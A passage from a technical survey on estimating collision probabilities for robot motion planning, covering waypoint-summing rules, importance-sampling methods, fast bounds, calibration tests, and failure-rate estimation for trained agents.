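where the matrix Mₜ describes the robot, filter and controller together, and nₜ is normal noise with mean zero and covariance Nₜ. The deviation is then also normal, and its covariance follows the recursion Σₜ₊₁ = MₜΣₜMₜᵀ + Nₜ. The planner can therefore calculate, before the robot moves, how its possible positions spread around each waypoint, meaning each point of the path at which the calculation is made. Berg, Abbeel and Goldberg, in *LQG-MP*, proposed using these distributions to judge the quality of a path. What remains is to combine them into one probability for the whole path.

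### Adding or multiplying waypoint probabilities

Let pᵢ be the probability that the robot is inside an obstacle at waypoint i. Before 2015, planners mostly combined these probabilities in one of two ways:

- the additive rule, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ;
- the multiplicative rule, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

The additive rule comes from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The rule is exact if no run can collide at more than one waypoint. The multiplicative rule is exact if collisions at different waypoints are independent. Real robots satisfy neither condition, because a robot that is half a metre off course at one waypoint is usually about as far off at the next.

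Suppose a path has 100 waypoints with a 1% chance of collision at each, and the robot's deviation is the same along the whole path, so that it collides at every waypoint or at none. The true collision probability is 1%. The additive rule gives 100%, and the multiplicative rule gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The sum of the pᵢ is the expected number of waypoints at which the robot is inside an obstacle. It equals the collision probability multiplied by the average number of such waypoints in a run that collides, which is 100 in this example. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) similarly integrates risk along the path and interprets the result as an expected number of collisions. This is a valid measure of risk, but limiting it is not the same as limiting the probability of a collision.

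In a less extreme example, a robot drives parallel to a wall 1.5 metres away, with no feedback. In each of 25 steps, its sideways position changes by an independent normal amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. After 25 steps, the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, so the wall is three standard deviations away and the robot ends beyond it with probability 0.135%. The probability that it is beyond the wall after at least one step is about 0.18%. Both rules give 0.58%, because a run that crosses the wall spends about three steps beyond it on average.

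Dividing each step into four smaller ones without changing the total noise raises the true collision probability slightly, to 0.22%, because more frequent checks catch a few brief crossings. The estimates from both rules rise to 2.1%.

Janson and colleagues prove that, as waypoints are added, this growth continues until both rules reject every path, however safe. Normally distributed noise can carry the robot any distance, so every point on a fixed path has a positive probability of collision, and on a path of finite length these probabilities all exceed some ε > 0. With k waypoints, the sum is at least kε, which tends to infinity as k grows, and the multiplicative rule gives at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 1. The argument also works for bounded noise if some stretch of the path has a positive risk.

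Using fewer waypoints creates the opposite problem, because neither rule accounts for what happens between them. An obstacle that nearly touches the path halfway between two waypoints may contribute almost nothing to the pᵢ of either one. A spacing fine enough to catch such obstacles may be too fine for the collisions to be independent.

Independence can still be a sensible assumption when the obstacle itself keeps changing. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, give falling debris and a stream of people as examples. For a stationary pillar whose position is uncertain, they recommend calculating the probability that the pillar is anywhere in the area the robot sweeps through. This single integral gives the collision probability for the whole path, without adding or multiplying probabilities from separate points along it.

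### Why planners still use these rules

The rules are very fast, and some planners need many risk estimates. For example, the controller in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) compares 400 candidate trajectories over 20 time steps, so it needs 8,000 collision probabilities each time it updates its plan. It keeps the computation manageable by using the same random points to evaluate many trajectories at once.

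An estimate ten times too high can still rank paths correctly if it is too high by a similar factor for all of them. Janson and colleagues therefore accept the rules for planners that minimise or penalise risk, since these only compare the safety of paths. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (Ichter, Schmerling and colleagues, 2016) likewise uses an approximate collision probability while searching through large numbers of candidate paths. A planner that must keep the collision probability below a fixed limit, such as 1%, needs the actual value.

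The additive rule also never underestimates the probability of a collision at the waypoints, whereas the multiplicative rule may. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) argues that the additive rule's overestimate is small in practice, because users usually set risk limits below 1% and a collision at one time step does not usually imply a collision at another. For example, if two independent events each have a probability of 0.5%, adding the probabilities overestimates the chance that at least one occurs by only 0.0025 percentage points. But the overestimate is only small if the time steps are far apart. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that it grows with the number of time steps, since the sum ignores the correlations between them.

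Even a large overestimate of the collision probability may not lengthen the path much. The tails of a normal distribution fall so quickly that, as Janson and colleagues point out, reducing a risk from 0.1% to 0.01% takes only about 20% more clearance. But if the extra clearance closes a gap between two obstacles, the planner must take a long detour or may find no path at all. With heavier-tailed noise, each reduction in risk would take more clearance, so overestimates would have a larger effect on the path.

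### Correcting for repeated collisions

One can instead multiply the probabilities that the robot is safe at each waypoint given that it was safe at all the earlier ones. The product is the exact probability that it is safe at every waypoint, but the conditional distributions are difficult to compute. A method from 2012 cuts off the part of each distribution that lies inside an obstacle and approximates the rest by a normal distribution. Janson and colleagues found it much better than the simple rules, but in their examples it could still be wrong by a factor of five or more, and the error grew with the number of waypoints.

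The simplest upper bound in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) is the sum of the pᵢ minus, for each pair of neighbouring waypoints, the probability of a collision at both. It counts how often the robot enters an obstacle instead of how many waypoints it spends inside one. For the 100 perfectly correlated waypoints, the bound is 100% − 99 × 1% = 1%, which is the true collision probability.

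They tested their bounds on 100 random paths, using 100,000 simulated runs of each path as the reference. The additive rule, capped at 100%, was wrong by an average of 41 percentage points. The bound from neighbouring pairs was wrong by 10 points and took 0.18 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for the simulations. A tighter bound that chooses the best set of pairs reduced the error to 9 points but took 2.4 seconds. The planner had only ensured that these paths avoided obstacles if followed exactly, so these averages are weak evidence of accuracy near a limit of 1%.

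Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, also count entries, but they include those between waypoints. Within each interval, they approximate the robot's distance to an obstacle by a random motion with constant drift and noise. An exact formula for this motion gives the probability that the robot reaches the obstacle before the interval ends. They tested the method on a simulated car, including on 50 paths optimised for a risk of at most 10%. The average risk of these paths was 3.2%. On average, the additive rule overestimated the risk by 48 percentage points, the 2012 method by 5, and their own method by 0.6.

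Frey and colleagues' method took about a third of a second, while 1,000 crude Monte Carlo runs took 39 seconds. But in 14% of the cases, it underestimated the risk by more than 5%. Error in the Monte Carlo reference may explain some of these cases, because 1,000 runs at a risk of 3.2% have a relative error of about 17%. They acknowledge that their estimate can count the same run more than once, so in principle it could still grow without limit as the intervals shrink.

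*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) estimates the probability that two vehicles collide at any time up to a planning horizon. It models collisions as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a rate that may vary over time. The probability of at least one collision is then 1 − exp(−R), where R is the integral of the rate over the horizon. Shorter time steps make the integral more accurate without inflating it, but the accuracy of the result still depends on the rate and the assumption of independence.

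### Shifting the noise towards an obstacle

Simulation avoids these approximations by drawing the noise for a whole run, calculating where the controller takes the robot, and checking whether it hits anything. Each run already includes the dependence between waypoints, and the check can be as fine as the user likes. However, estimating a risk of 1% to within ±10% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 38,000 runs, and the planner has to evaluate several paths before it finds a good one.

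Janson and colleagues reduce this number with a mixture proposal that steers simulated robots towards the obstacles. They build it in three steps.

For each waypoint, they first find the nearest point of each surrounding obstacle by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations of the robot's position. For a displacement d, it is √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d), where Σ is the covariance of the position. If the robot tends to drift sideways and rarely runs ahead of schedule, an obstacle one metre to the side may be nearer in this sense than an obstacle half a metre ahead. They then replace each obstacle by a half-plane whose edge is tangent, at the nearest point, to the ellipse of equally likely positions. They leave out points that lie behind another obstacle's half-plane.

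Next, they calculate the most likely way for the noise to bring the robot to each of these points. Let Δₛ be the amount by which they shift the mean of the noise at step s. To reach a point at waypoint t, they minimise

Σₛ ΔₛᵀNₛ⁻¹Δₛ,

subject to the condition that the shifts, carried forward through the controller, move the robot's average position at waypoint t to the chosen point. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer solves quickly. The noise keeps its original covariance, so each component of the mixture is an exponential tilt of the nominal distribution. One tilt per half-plane is enough because its nearest point is a dominating point. When the controller is good at correcting errors, the largest shifts come shortly before waypoint t, since it would cancel most of an earlier push.

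These two formulas should contain the inverses of the covariance matrices, but the paper prints the matrices themselves. As printed, the formulas would make the noisiest directions the hardest to move in, which is the opposite of what the text describes.

The last step sets each component's share of the samples in proportion to the probability that the robot is beyond that component's half-plane at the corresponding waypoint. To save time, Janson and colleagues drop the components they expect to sample less than once. The remaining components can still generate every possible run, so the estimate stays unbiased.

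### The wall example with shifted noise

Suppose we want only the probability that the robot beside the wall ends beyond it after 25 steps. The noise level is the same in every step and there is no controller, so the least-squares solution divides the 1.5 metres equally and shifts each step by 0.06 metres. Each shift is smaller than the noise of 0.1 metres, but together they move the average final position to the wall, so about half of the simulated robots end beyond it.

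If S is the final position, the importance weight of a run is

w = exp(4.5 − 6S).

With the wall at three standard deviations, the likelihood ratio is 0.011 at the wall and falls quickly beyond it. The relative variance, calculated as in the earlier example of a normal variable above 4, is about 3.4. A 10% relative error therefore takes about 340 samples, compared with about 74,000 for crude Monte Carlo.

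Dividing the shift equally among the steps is essential. If we put all 1.5 metres into the last step, half of the robots would still end beyond the wall, but each would have needed an error of about 15 standard deviations in that single step. Their weights would be around 10⁻⁴⁹, so in practice the estimate would be close to zero. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take more than 10⁹⁶ samples.

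The probability of a collision anywhere along the path is harder to estimate with this proposal. A robot that crosses the wall halfway and then drifts back has a much larger weight than one that ends at the wall. The weight can be as high as 90 if the robot returns to its original line. If we check for contact continuously, the true probability is 0.27%, and estimating it with a 10% relative error takes about 860 samples instead of 340. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 37,000.

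For this reason, Janson and colleagues aim components at different waypoints. The component for step 20, for example, shifts each of the first 20 steps by 0.075 metres and leaves the last five unchanged. In the wall example, this component would receive about 7% of the samples, and the component for step 25 would receive 23%. With 300 samples, the method would drop the components for the first 13 steps.

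### Control variates

Janson and colleagues also use the additive rule as a control variate to improve the simulation. A control variate is a second quantity, with a known true mean, calculated from the same samples. If its sample average is above its true mean, the estimated collision probability is probably too high too, and they can correct it.

In the wall example, let f be 1 if the robot is beyond the wall after any of the 25 steps and 0 otherwise. Let h be the number of steps after which it is beyond the wall. We do not know the mean of f, but the additive rule gives the exact mean of h, θ = 0.0058. If h averages 0.0070 in a batch of samples, the robot is beyond the wall too often in that batch, so the batch's collision estimate is probably too high.

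The combined estimate, with averages over the m samples from the mixture, is

p̂ = average of f·w − β (average of h·w − θ).

The best β is the slope of a regression of f·w on h·w, which one can calculate from the same samples. This introduces a small bias that becomes negligible compared with the random error as m grows. In crude Monte Carlo, a control variate multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between f and h. Janson and colleagues regularly found correlations of about 0.8, which would reduce the variance to 36% of its original value. The reduction may differ in the combined method, where it depends on the correlation between f·w and h·w.

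For real obstacles, h counts crossings of the half-planes. The probability that a normal variable falls beyond a straight line is easy to calculate exactly, and so is θ. The simulation still determines f by checking for collisions with the obstacles themselves, so a poor half-plane approximation makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

### Finding a path with the right risk

Monte Carlo Motion Planning (MCMP), the full method of Janson and colleagues, uses these estimates to search for a path. It relies on an ordinary planner that ignores noise, and makes the planner more cautious by enlarging the obstacles:

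1. Set a lower and an upper limit for the enlargement, such as zero and the size of the whole area.
2. Enlarge all obstacles by the midpoint of the two limits and find the cheapest path around them.
3. Estimate the collision probability of this path with the real obstacles. If there is no path, count the probability as zero.
4. If the estimate is above α, raise the lower limit to the midpoint. Otherwise, lower the upper limit to the midpoint.
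5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Most rounds don't need a precise estimate. If the risk is clearly 5% or clearly 0.1%, the search can move on after a few samples, so MCMP stops each simulation once the estimated error is small enough for the decision. A user who wants to report the risk of the final path should estimate it again with fresh samples, since the search selected that path using noisy estimates.

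The search can get stuck when enlarging the obstacles closes a gap. In one test with a target of 1%, the path through a gap had a risk of 1.5%. Enlarging the obstacles slightly more closed the gap, and the planner switched to a longer route with a risk of 0.3%. A shorter version of that route would have met the target, but it required enlarging the obstacles less, which reopened the gap. The search therefore alternated between a path that was too risky and one that was safer than necessary.

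Janson and colleagues solved this with a step called "block and backtrack", which takes more computing time. They place an extra obstacle in the gap, at the waypoint where a collision is most likely, and reset the lower limit. The planner then has to use the longer route, and the search can reduce that route's clearance until the risk reaches 1%.

### Results

Janson and colleagues tested MCMP in two and three dimensions on two kinds of simulated robot. A single integrator sets its velocity directly, while a double integrator sets its acceleration and so cannot stop or turn instantly. They ran each problem 400 times with a target risk of 1%. The table compares the average estimates for the paths that MCMP chose in two of the problems, with standard deviations after the ±.

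| Estimate | Single integrator, 2D | Double integrator, 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo reference | 1.01 ± 0.06% | 0.66 ± 0.33% |
| Additive rule | 22.7 ± 2.4% | 12.3 ± 5.9% |
| Multiplicative rule | 20.4 ± 1.9% | 11.7 ± 5.4% |
| Conditional method from 2012 | 2.0 ± 0.2% | 0.59 ± 0.32% |

The two simple rules overestimated the risk by a factor of about 20. In the other three problems, the multiplicative rule averaged between 12% and 39%. The conditional method was within about a factor of two, but it was too high in one problem and too low in the other. It also gives no standard error.

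For the double integrator, the true risk was below the 1% target because the planner connected a fixed set of points and did not smooth the resulting path. Its paths changed in jumps as the obstacles grew, so often no available path had a risk of exactly 1%, and MCMP returned a safer one.

The next table gives the average computing effort for a complete search on one 2.0 GHz processor. Planning time excludes calculations the robot can do in advance, which took from 0.35 seconds for the single integrator to 21 seconds for the double integrator in 3D.

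| Problem | Paths evaluated | Simulated runs in total | Planning time | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator, 3D | 6.3 | 1,667 | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Double integrator, 2D | 8.6 | 2,383 | 2.9 s | 5.8 s |
| Double integrator, 3D | 7.8 | 2,117 | 6.3 s | 7.5 s |

MCMP used fewer than 300 runs per path on average. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 38,000 runs to establish that a single path's risk is between 0.9% and 1.1%. This comparison somewhat overstates MCMP's advantage, because MCMP did not need this precision in every round.

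The total time was 5 to 14 seconds, close to real time but too slow for a robot that replans every second or two. Janson and colleagues expected large gains from running the simulations in parallel, because each run is independent. Simulation took 54% to 67% of that time in these three problems, so even an instant estimate would have shortened the search by about two thirds at most.

All of these robots were modelled as points with linear motion and normal noise. Schmerling and Pavone (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, extended the approach to robots with nonlinear motion and real shapes. They also noted that the original mixture can become less efficient when waypoints are very close together, because neighbouring components then target almost the same collision.

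## Collision probability for nonlinear robots with real shapes

The mixture proposal of Janson and colleagues assumes a point robot with linear motion and normally distributed noise. An airplane does not fit this model. Its change in position depends on the sines and cosines of its course and climb angles, so even normally distributed errors in the controls lead to position errors that are not normally distributed. A wing tip can also hit a building while the centre of the plane is well clear.

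Schmerling and Pavone simulate the plane's exact motion and real shape, and use a linear approximation of the motion only to build the proposal distribution. This causes no bias, because the importance weight of a run depends only on the densities of its noise under the original and proposal distributions. They warn that estimates converge much more slowly if the proposal is also built by enclosing the plane in a sphere.

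Shorter time steps also make the original mixture less effective, because neighbouring components overlap more. Each waypoint near an obstacle adds to that obstacle's share of the samples, so obstacles that stay close to the path for longer get too many. Suppose a robot hits a long wall and a thin pillar with probability 0.5% each, and that a run that hits the wall has 20 waypoints beyond it, while a run that hits the pillar has one. The wall's components then receive 20 samples for every one aimed at the pillar. An equal split would make the weights of the pillar collisions about ten times smaller.

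### Finding likely contact points

Schmerling and Pavone treat the robot and its surroundings as collections of convex parts, such as a wing, a tail or a wall. For each pair of parts, d(x) is the distance between them when the robot is in state x. It is zero when the parts touch and negative when they overlap. The goal is to find the state with d(x) = 0 that is nearest to the planned state in Mahalanobis distance.

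The search starts at the planned state and repeats the Newton step

x ← x − d(x) Σg / (gᵀΣg),

where g is the gradient of d and Σ is the covariance of the robot's state. If d were linear, one step would bring the parts exactly into contact. The factor Σ makes the step larger in directions in which the robot tends to drift.

Once the parts touch, a second search moves along the set of contact states to reduce the Mahalanobis distance further, typically by about 5%. A 5% reduction, from 3 standard deviations to 2.85, raises the corresponding tail probability by about 60%. Both searches are local, so they can miss a closer contact.

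### Choosing the noise for each contact

For each contact point, the method looks for a noise distribution that makes that collision typical. It measures how well a proposal Q does with a Rényi divergence,

D₂(π*‖Q) = log ∫ π*(x)²/Q(x) dx,

where π* is the zero-variance distribution. For a failure probability, the relative variance of a single weighted sample is exactly exp(D₂) − 1, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the variance.

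Since π* is unknown, Schmerling and Pavone replace it with the nominal distribution P and require the average path to reach the contact point. Under the linear approximation, they minimise

μᵀ(2S − R)⁻¹μ − ½ log(|2S − R| |R| / |S|²),

where R is the nominal covariance of the noise, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of the proposal. With S fixed at R, only μᵀR⁻¹μ remains, which gives the mean shift of Janson and colleagues. The new method starts from that solution and then alternates between improving S and improving μ. If the real noise is not normal, the components are shifted and stretched copies of it.

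Schmerling and Pavone expect the adjusted covariance to reduce the variance further, but replacing π* with P can increase it instead. In the earlier wall example, where the robot drifts for 25 steps, minimizing the objective exactly raises the noise variance in every step by about 53%. Estimating the probability that the robot ends beyond the wall would then take about 2,400 samples instead of 340. The objective penalizes large weights on all nominal runs, including the harmless ones. Wider noise may still help when the linear approximation puts the contact point in the wrong place, but the airplane experiment does not test its effect separately.

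### Learning the mixture weights

The mixture could have one component for every combination of time step, robot part and obstacle, but Schmerling and Pavone keep only the contacts with the smallest Mahalanobis distances. They then fix the components q₁, …, q_D and adjust only their shares α₁, …, α_D.

This is a much easier problem than choosing means and covariances, because it is convex. The expected square of a weighted sample is

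M(α) = ∫ f(x) P(x)² / [α₁q₁(x) + … + α_D q_D(x)] dx,

where f is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. For any fixed x, the denominator is linear in α, and the reciprocal of a positive linear function is convex. Integrating with nonnegative factors preserves convexity, so M has no local minimum that is worse than the best one. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, prove this and show that it still holds when one optimises control variates at the same time.

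The shares are adjusted by stochastic mirror descent, a gradient method that works with their logarithms. After each batch of, say, 20 runs, the method

1. computes w² q_d/Q for each run that collided, where w is its importance weight and Q is the density of the current mixture, and averages this over the batch, counting safe runs as zero;
2. multiplies α_d by the exponential of a step size times this average;
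3. rescales the shares so that they sum to one.

A component's share of the mixture therefore grows when it would have produced the heavily weighted collisions more often. The exponential keeps every share positive, and the step size shrinks as one over the square root of the batch number. Every run also counts towards the final estimate, with a weight computed from the mixture that generated it.

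Schmerling and Pavone divide the weighted number of collisions by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This self-normalised estimate has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. With m runs, its relative error cannot fall much below 2/√m, however good the proposal is. Their printed variance formula appears to have an extra division by m, which would understate the standard error by a factor of √m, but the reported results don't seem to contain this mistake.

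Adjusting the shares helps most when many components are useless. He and Owen tested this by estimating a failure probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ spread over eight regions, each 16 times less likely than the one before. Most of their 109 components were badly placed or had the wrong spread. Compared with crude Monte Carlo, equal shares reduced the variance by a factor of 65, and shares optimised on a pilot sample of 10,000 reduced it by a factor of 1,664.

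He and Owen give every component at least a tenth of an equal share of the samples, in case the share estimated from the pilot sample is too low. In their example, this can raise the variance by at most about 11%. They also recommend drawing a fixed number of samples from each component instead of picking components at random. Fixing the numbers can reduce the variance and never increases it.

### The defensive mixture

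The contact search may miss a way of colliding, especially when the motion is nonlinear. A defensive mixture guards against this by keeping the nominal distribution as one of the components. If its share is λ, then Q(x) ≥ λP(x) for every x, and so

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) ≤ 1/λ.

With a share of 10%, no weight exceeds 10. The expected square of a weighted sample is then at most p/λ, where p is the collision probability, so the sample's variance is at most p/λ − p². For small p, this is at most about 1/λ times the variance of crude Monte Carlo, even if every other component is useless. The other components lose a share λ of the samples, which raises the expected square by a factor of at most 1/(1 − λ), or 11% for λ = 0.1. A known limit on the weights also makes it possible to prove confidence bounds, as a later section explains.

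The bound does not ensure that the sample contains every kind of collision. Suppose the search misses a kind that occurs with a probability of 0.1%. Of 1,000 runs, about 100 come from the nominal component, and there is only a 10% chance that any of them collides in this way. If one does, its weight of nearly 10 adds about one percentage point to the estimate.

### The airplane experiment

Schmerling and Pavone tested the method on a simulated airplane with eight state variables and three controls. The airplane flies a 13-second path past obstacles in 100 time steps, guided by an LQG controller with a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear motion. The true collision probability is about 0.4%. The mixture combined the nominal distribution with nine contact components. The nominal distribution's share started at 50% and could not fall below 10%.

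The table shows averages over 30 trials of 1,000 simulated flights each.

| Method | Estimated probability | Standard error | Time for 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive importance sampling | 0.436% | 0.043% | 4.5 s |
| Importance sampling with fixed shares | 0.416% | 0.048% | 4.5 s |
| Crude Monte Carlo | 0.471% | 0.209% | 2.3 s |

The adaptive method had about 24 times less variance than crude Monte Carlo. Each flight took about twice as long to simulate, because the method has to evaluate the probability densities, and building the components took another 0.28 seconds. For the same computing time, its variance was therefore about 12 times lower. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 55 seconds, four times as long as the flight itself, to reach the same standard error.

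Most of the gain came from the components, since the version with fixed shares did nearly as well on average. Adjusting the shares could help much less than in He and Owen's example because there were only nine contacts, all plausible. But in the run that Schmerling and Pavone plotted, the estimate with fixed shares jumped twice when a collision with a very large weight appeared. The nominal share was 50%, so no weight could exceed 2, but a single collision with that weight among the first 500 flights would add 0.4 percentage points, about as much as the true probability. Just before such a jump, the estimate and its standard error are both too low.

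The learned shares did not follow any simple rule. The most likely contact was a wing strike at step 82, with a half-space probability of 0.177%. This was about 15 times the 0.012% probability of the body hitting the same surroundings in that step. But after 20,000 flights, the wing strike's share was less than four times the body strike's. The shares were still changing after 2,000 flights, so they are far from optimal in a run of 1,000.

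### Bounds for planners that need quick answers

An estimate that takes several seconds is practical for checking a finished path, but too slow for the many checks a planner makes during its search. Most of the recent methods below replace simulation with a calculation that gives an upper bound or a simple safety condition, and none use importance sampling.

In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a car collides with another vehicle whose position and heading are uncertain. They cover each vehicle with overlapping circles. If the vehicles collide, a circle on one must overlap a circle on the other, so the probability of such an overlap is an upper bound on the collision probability. For each position of the other vehicle, they calculate which headings cause an overlap and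 use a formula to find the probability of those headings. This leaves a two-dimensional integral over position, which they evaluate on a grid.

More circles fit the vehicle more closely. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, two circles extend about 54 centimetres past each side, and three extend about 27. When two cars passed in opposite directions, the two-circle bound was up to ten percentage points above the three-circle bound, and a fourth circle made little difference.

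Crude Monte Carlo needed about 10,000 samples for acceptable accuracy and then took 23 times as long as the three-circle bound. With 1,000 samples, its random errors disrupted the planner. An optimiser often settles on a plan right at the risk limit, so a slightly higher risk estimate in the next evaluation makes the plan unacceptable. In eight simulations of the same overtaking manoeuvre, the planner produced eight different paths, and in four of the simulations it became unable to find an acceptable plan. With the bound, it always produced the same smooth path. Importance sampling would reduce these random errors but not remove them, so a bound may be better for planning even when it is less accurate.

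Robot arms work close to objects whose orientation they may misjudge. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Probabilistic Collision Detection for Motion Planning Under Sensing Uncertainty*, average the rotated copies of an object that the sensors report and enlarge the result by 20%. For position errors, they use a single half-space that contains every colliding position, much like the half-planes of Janson and colleagues. The half-space step gives an upper bound, but the enlarged shape is not guaranteed to give one, because the 20% was chosen empirically and covers only most of the rotated surfaces.

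The table compares two versions of the half-space bound with the airplane simulations. The ranges cover tests on ellipsoids and box-like shapes.

| Method | What it estimates | Time per estimate | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast half-space bound | One pair of objects at one moment | 0.0002 s | 2 to 56 |
| Tight half-space bound | One pair of objects at one moment | 0.009 to 0.014 s | 1 to 42 |
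| Adaptive importance sampling, 1,000 runs | A whole path | 4.7 s | 0.04 |
| Crude Monte Carlo, 1,000 runs | A whole path | 2.3 s | 0.2 |

The largest errors came from box-like shapes, which the fast bound has to enclose in ellipsoids. Wang and colleagues therefore use the fast bound first and calculate the tight one only if the fast bound exceeds the risk limit. In a test with few obstacles, this two-step check shortened planning from 21 to 13 seconds, because the planner no longer had to avoid imaginary collisions. In a narrow space with a different planner, it lengthened planning from 5.7 to 8.4 seconds.

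They also replayed the planned paths in simulation, using real measurements of the objects' positions and orientations. The arm hit something in 29% of cases when the planner had ignored sensing errors, in 9% when it had allowed for position errors, and in 2% when it had allowed for both position and orientation errors. The planner's 5% limit on collision probability applied to each pair of objects at each moment, so these rates do not show whether the risk estimates were accurate for a whole path.

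Mohamed, Ali and Liu (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, turn the risk limit into a deterministic condition. They model the robot and nearby pedestrians as circles. Their controller samples many possible paths and gives more weight to lower-cost ones, but it does not use the weights to estimate a collision probability.

### Comparing stated risks with actual collisions

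Every method so far takes the distribution of the errors as given. If a robot's sensors are less accurate than that distribution implies, a precise estimate of the collision probability can still be badly wrong. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) tests for this by checking whether a planner's stated risks are calibrated, so that, for example, collisions happen in about 1% of the moments to which it assigns a 1% risk.

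They simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor full of pedestrians and deliberately distorted two of its inputs, its uncertainty about its own position and about where the pedestrians would go. An input is overconfident if it understates the errors and underconfident if it overstates them. The planner estimated its risk by crude Monte Carlo integration with 20,000 points per time step and had a risk limit of 5%. The table shows the results for the most crowded corridor.

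| Pedestrian prediction | Robot's own position | Average stated risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

The stated risk was too low in all four cases, by factors of about 3 to 130. Part of the gap may arise because the planner, as Serfling and colleagues describe it, checks a square with sides of 0.8 metres, while the test counts a collision whenever a pedestrian is within 0.8 metres of the robot. The test therefore covers a circle with about three times the area of the square, which could explain the whole gap in the third row but not the gaps in the first two.

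Serfling and colleagues also score each prediction with the log loss, which heavily penalises a collision to which the planner had assigned a probability near zero. With both inputs overconfident, the log loss was 1.04. Predicting a 4.8% risk at every step would have scored about 0.19. The planner in the third row scored 0.13, so its estimates carried useful information, but it moved much more slowly.

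With both uncertainties overstated, the robot drove faster than in the third row, and fewer runs succeeded. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose a robot is heading straight for the predicted position of a pedestrian, and they collide if they come within 0.8 metres of each other. If the position error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, the collision probability is 72%. If the standard deviation is 3 metres, the probability is only 3.5%, because the pedestrian's possible positions are spread over a much larger area, so the planner accepts the path. Importance sampling would give the same 3.5% with fewer samples.

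## Measuring how often a trained agent fails

The planners in the previous section could calculate their proposals from equations for the robot's motion and noise, but there are no such equations for a trained neural network's mistakes. The tester runs the network as a black box and learns only whether it passed or failed. Usually the tester can choose the starting condition, such as the shape of the road, but cannot control what happens afterwards, including sensor noise and the agent's random choices.

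Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a method for this case in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They train a failure predictor, which estimates the probability that the agent fails from a given starting condition, and use it to choose which conditions to test.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A failure predictor has to be trained on examples of failure. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training for about 300,000. A test as long as the whole training run would contain about three falls, too few to train the predictor. The cross-entropy method doesn't help either, because each episode only passes or fails, with no intermediate score to guide the search.

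Uesato and colleagues instead use data already produced during training. Earlier versions of the agent failed more often, so these data contain many failures. For each episode, the predictor receives the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and learns to predict whether the agent failed. The researchers leave out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very frequently, and use the last 150,000 to 200,000 episodes. To predict failures of the finished agent, they give the predictor the final stage of training as input.

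This works if weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. In the simplest case, the failure probability is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many failures per episode for learning which conditions are difficult. The predictor's estimate of the final agent's weakness may be wrong, but this error multiplies all its predictions by the same factor, so the ranking of the conditions and the proposal built from the predictions stay the same.

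### The square-root rule

Let r(x) be the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. As before, f is the nominal density, g is the proposal density and w = f/g is the importance weight. The overall failure probability is p = ∫ r(x) f(x) dx. A weighted sample equals w(x) if the agent fails and 0 if it passes, so its expected square is

M = ∫ r(x) w(x)² g(x) dx = ∫ r(x) f(x)²/g(x) dx.

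The mean is p for every permissible g, so the best proposal is the one that minimises M. Since g integrates to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

M ≥ [∫ √r(x) f(x) dx]²,

with equality when g is proportional to √r(x) f(x). The best proposal therefore samples each condition in proportion to its nominal density times the square root of its failure probability.

If the starting condition determines the outcome, r(x) is either 0 or 1, so it equals its square root and the rule gives the zero-variance distribution. When the outcome is partly random, conditions with a low failure probability need a larger share of the samples than their share of p, because most of those samples are passes and provide little information.

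As an invented example, suppose one in 10,000 of the robot's crossings starts on loose stones, where it always overturns, and one in 100 starts on wet grass, where it overturns 1% of the time. The robot never overturns anywhere else. Each surface contributes 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability.

| Proposal | Share of trials on stones | Share on grass | Trials for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
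| Nominal distribution | 0.01% | 1% | 500,000 |
| Proportional to r(x) f(x) | 50% | 50% | 4,950 |
| Proportional to √r(x) f(x) | 9% | 91% | 2,925 |

The best sampling rate for REASA depended on root-mean-square targets for the same reason. The root mean square of a pass/fail outcome is √r(x). Uesato and colleagues describe the best proposal for other kinds of outcomes as an open question, but the same inequality shows that it is found by replacing √r(x) with the root-mean-square cost from x.

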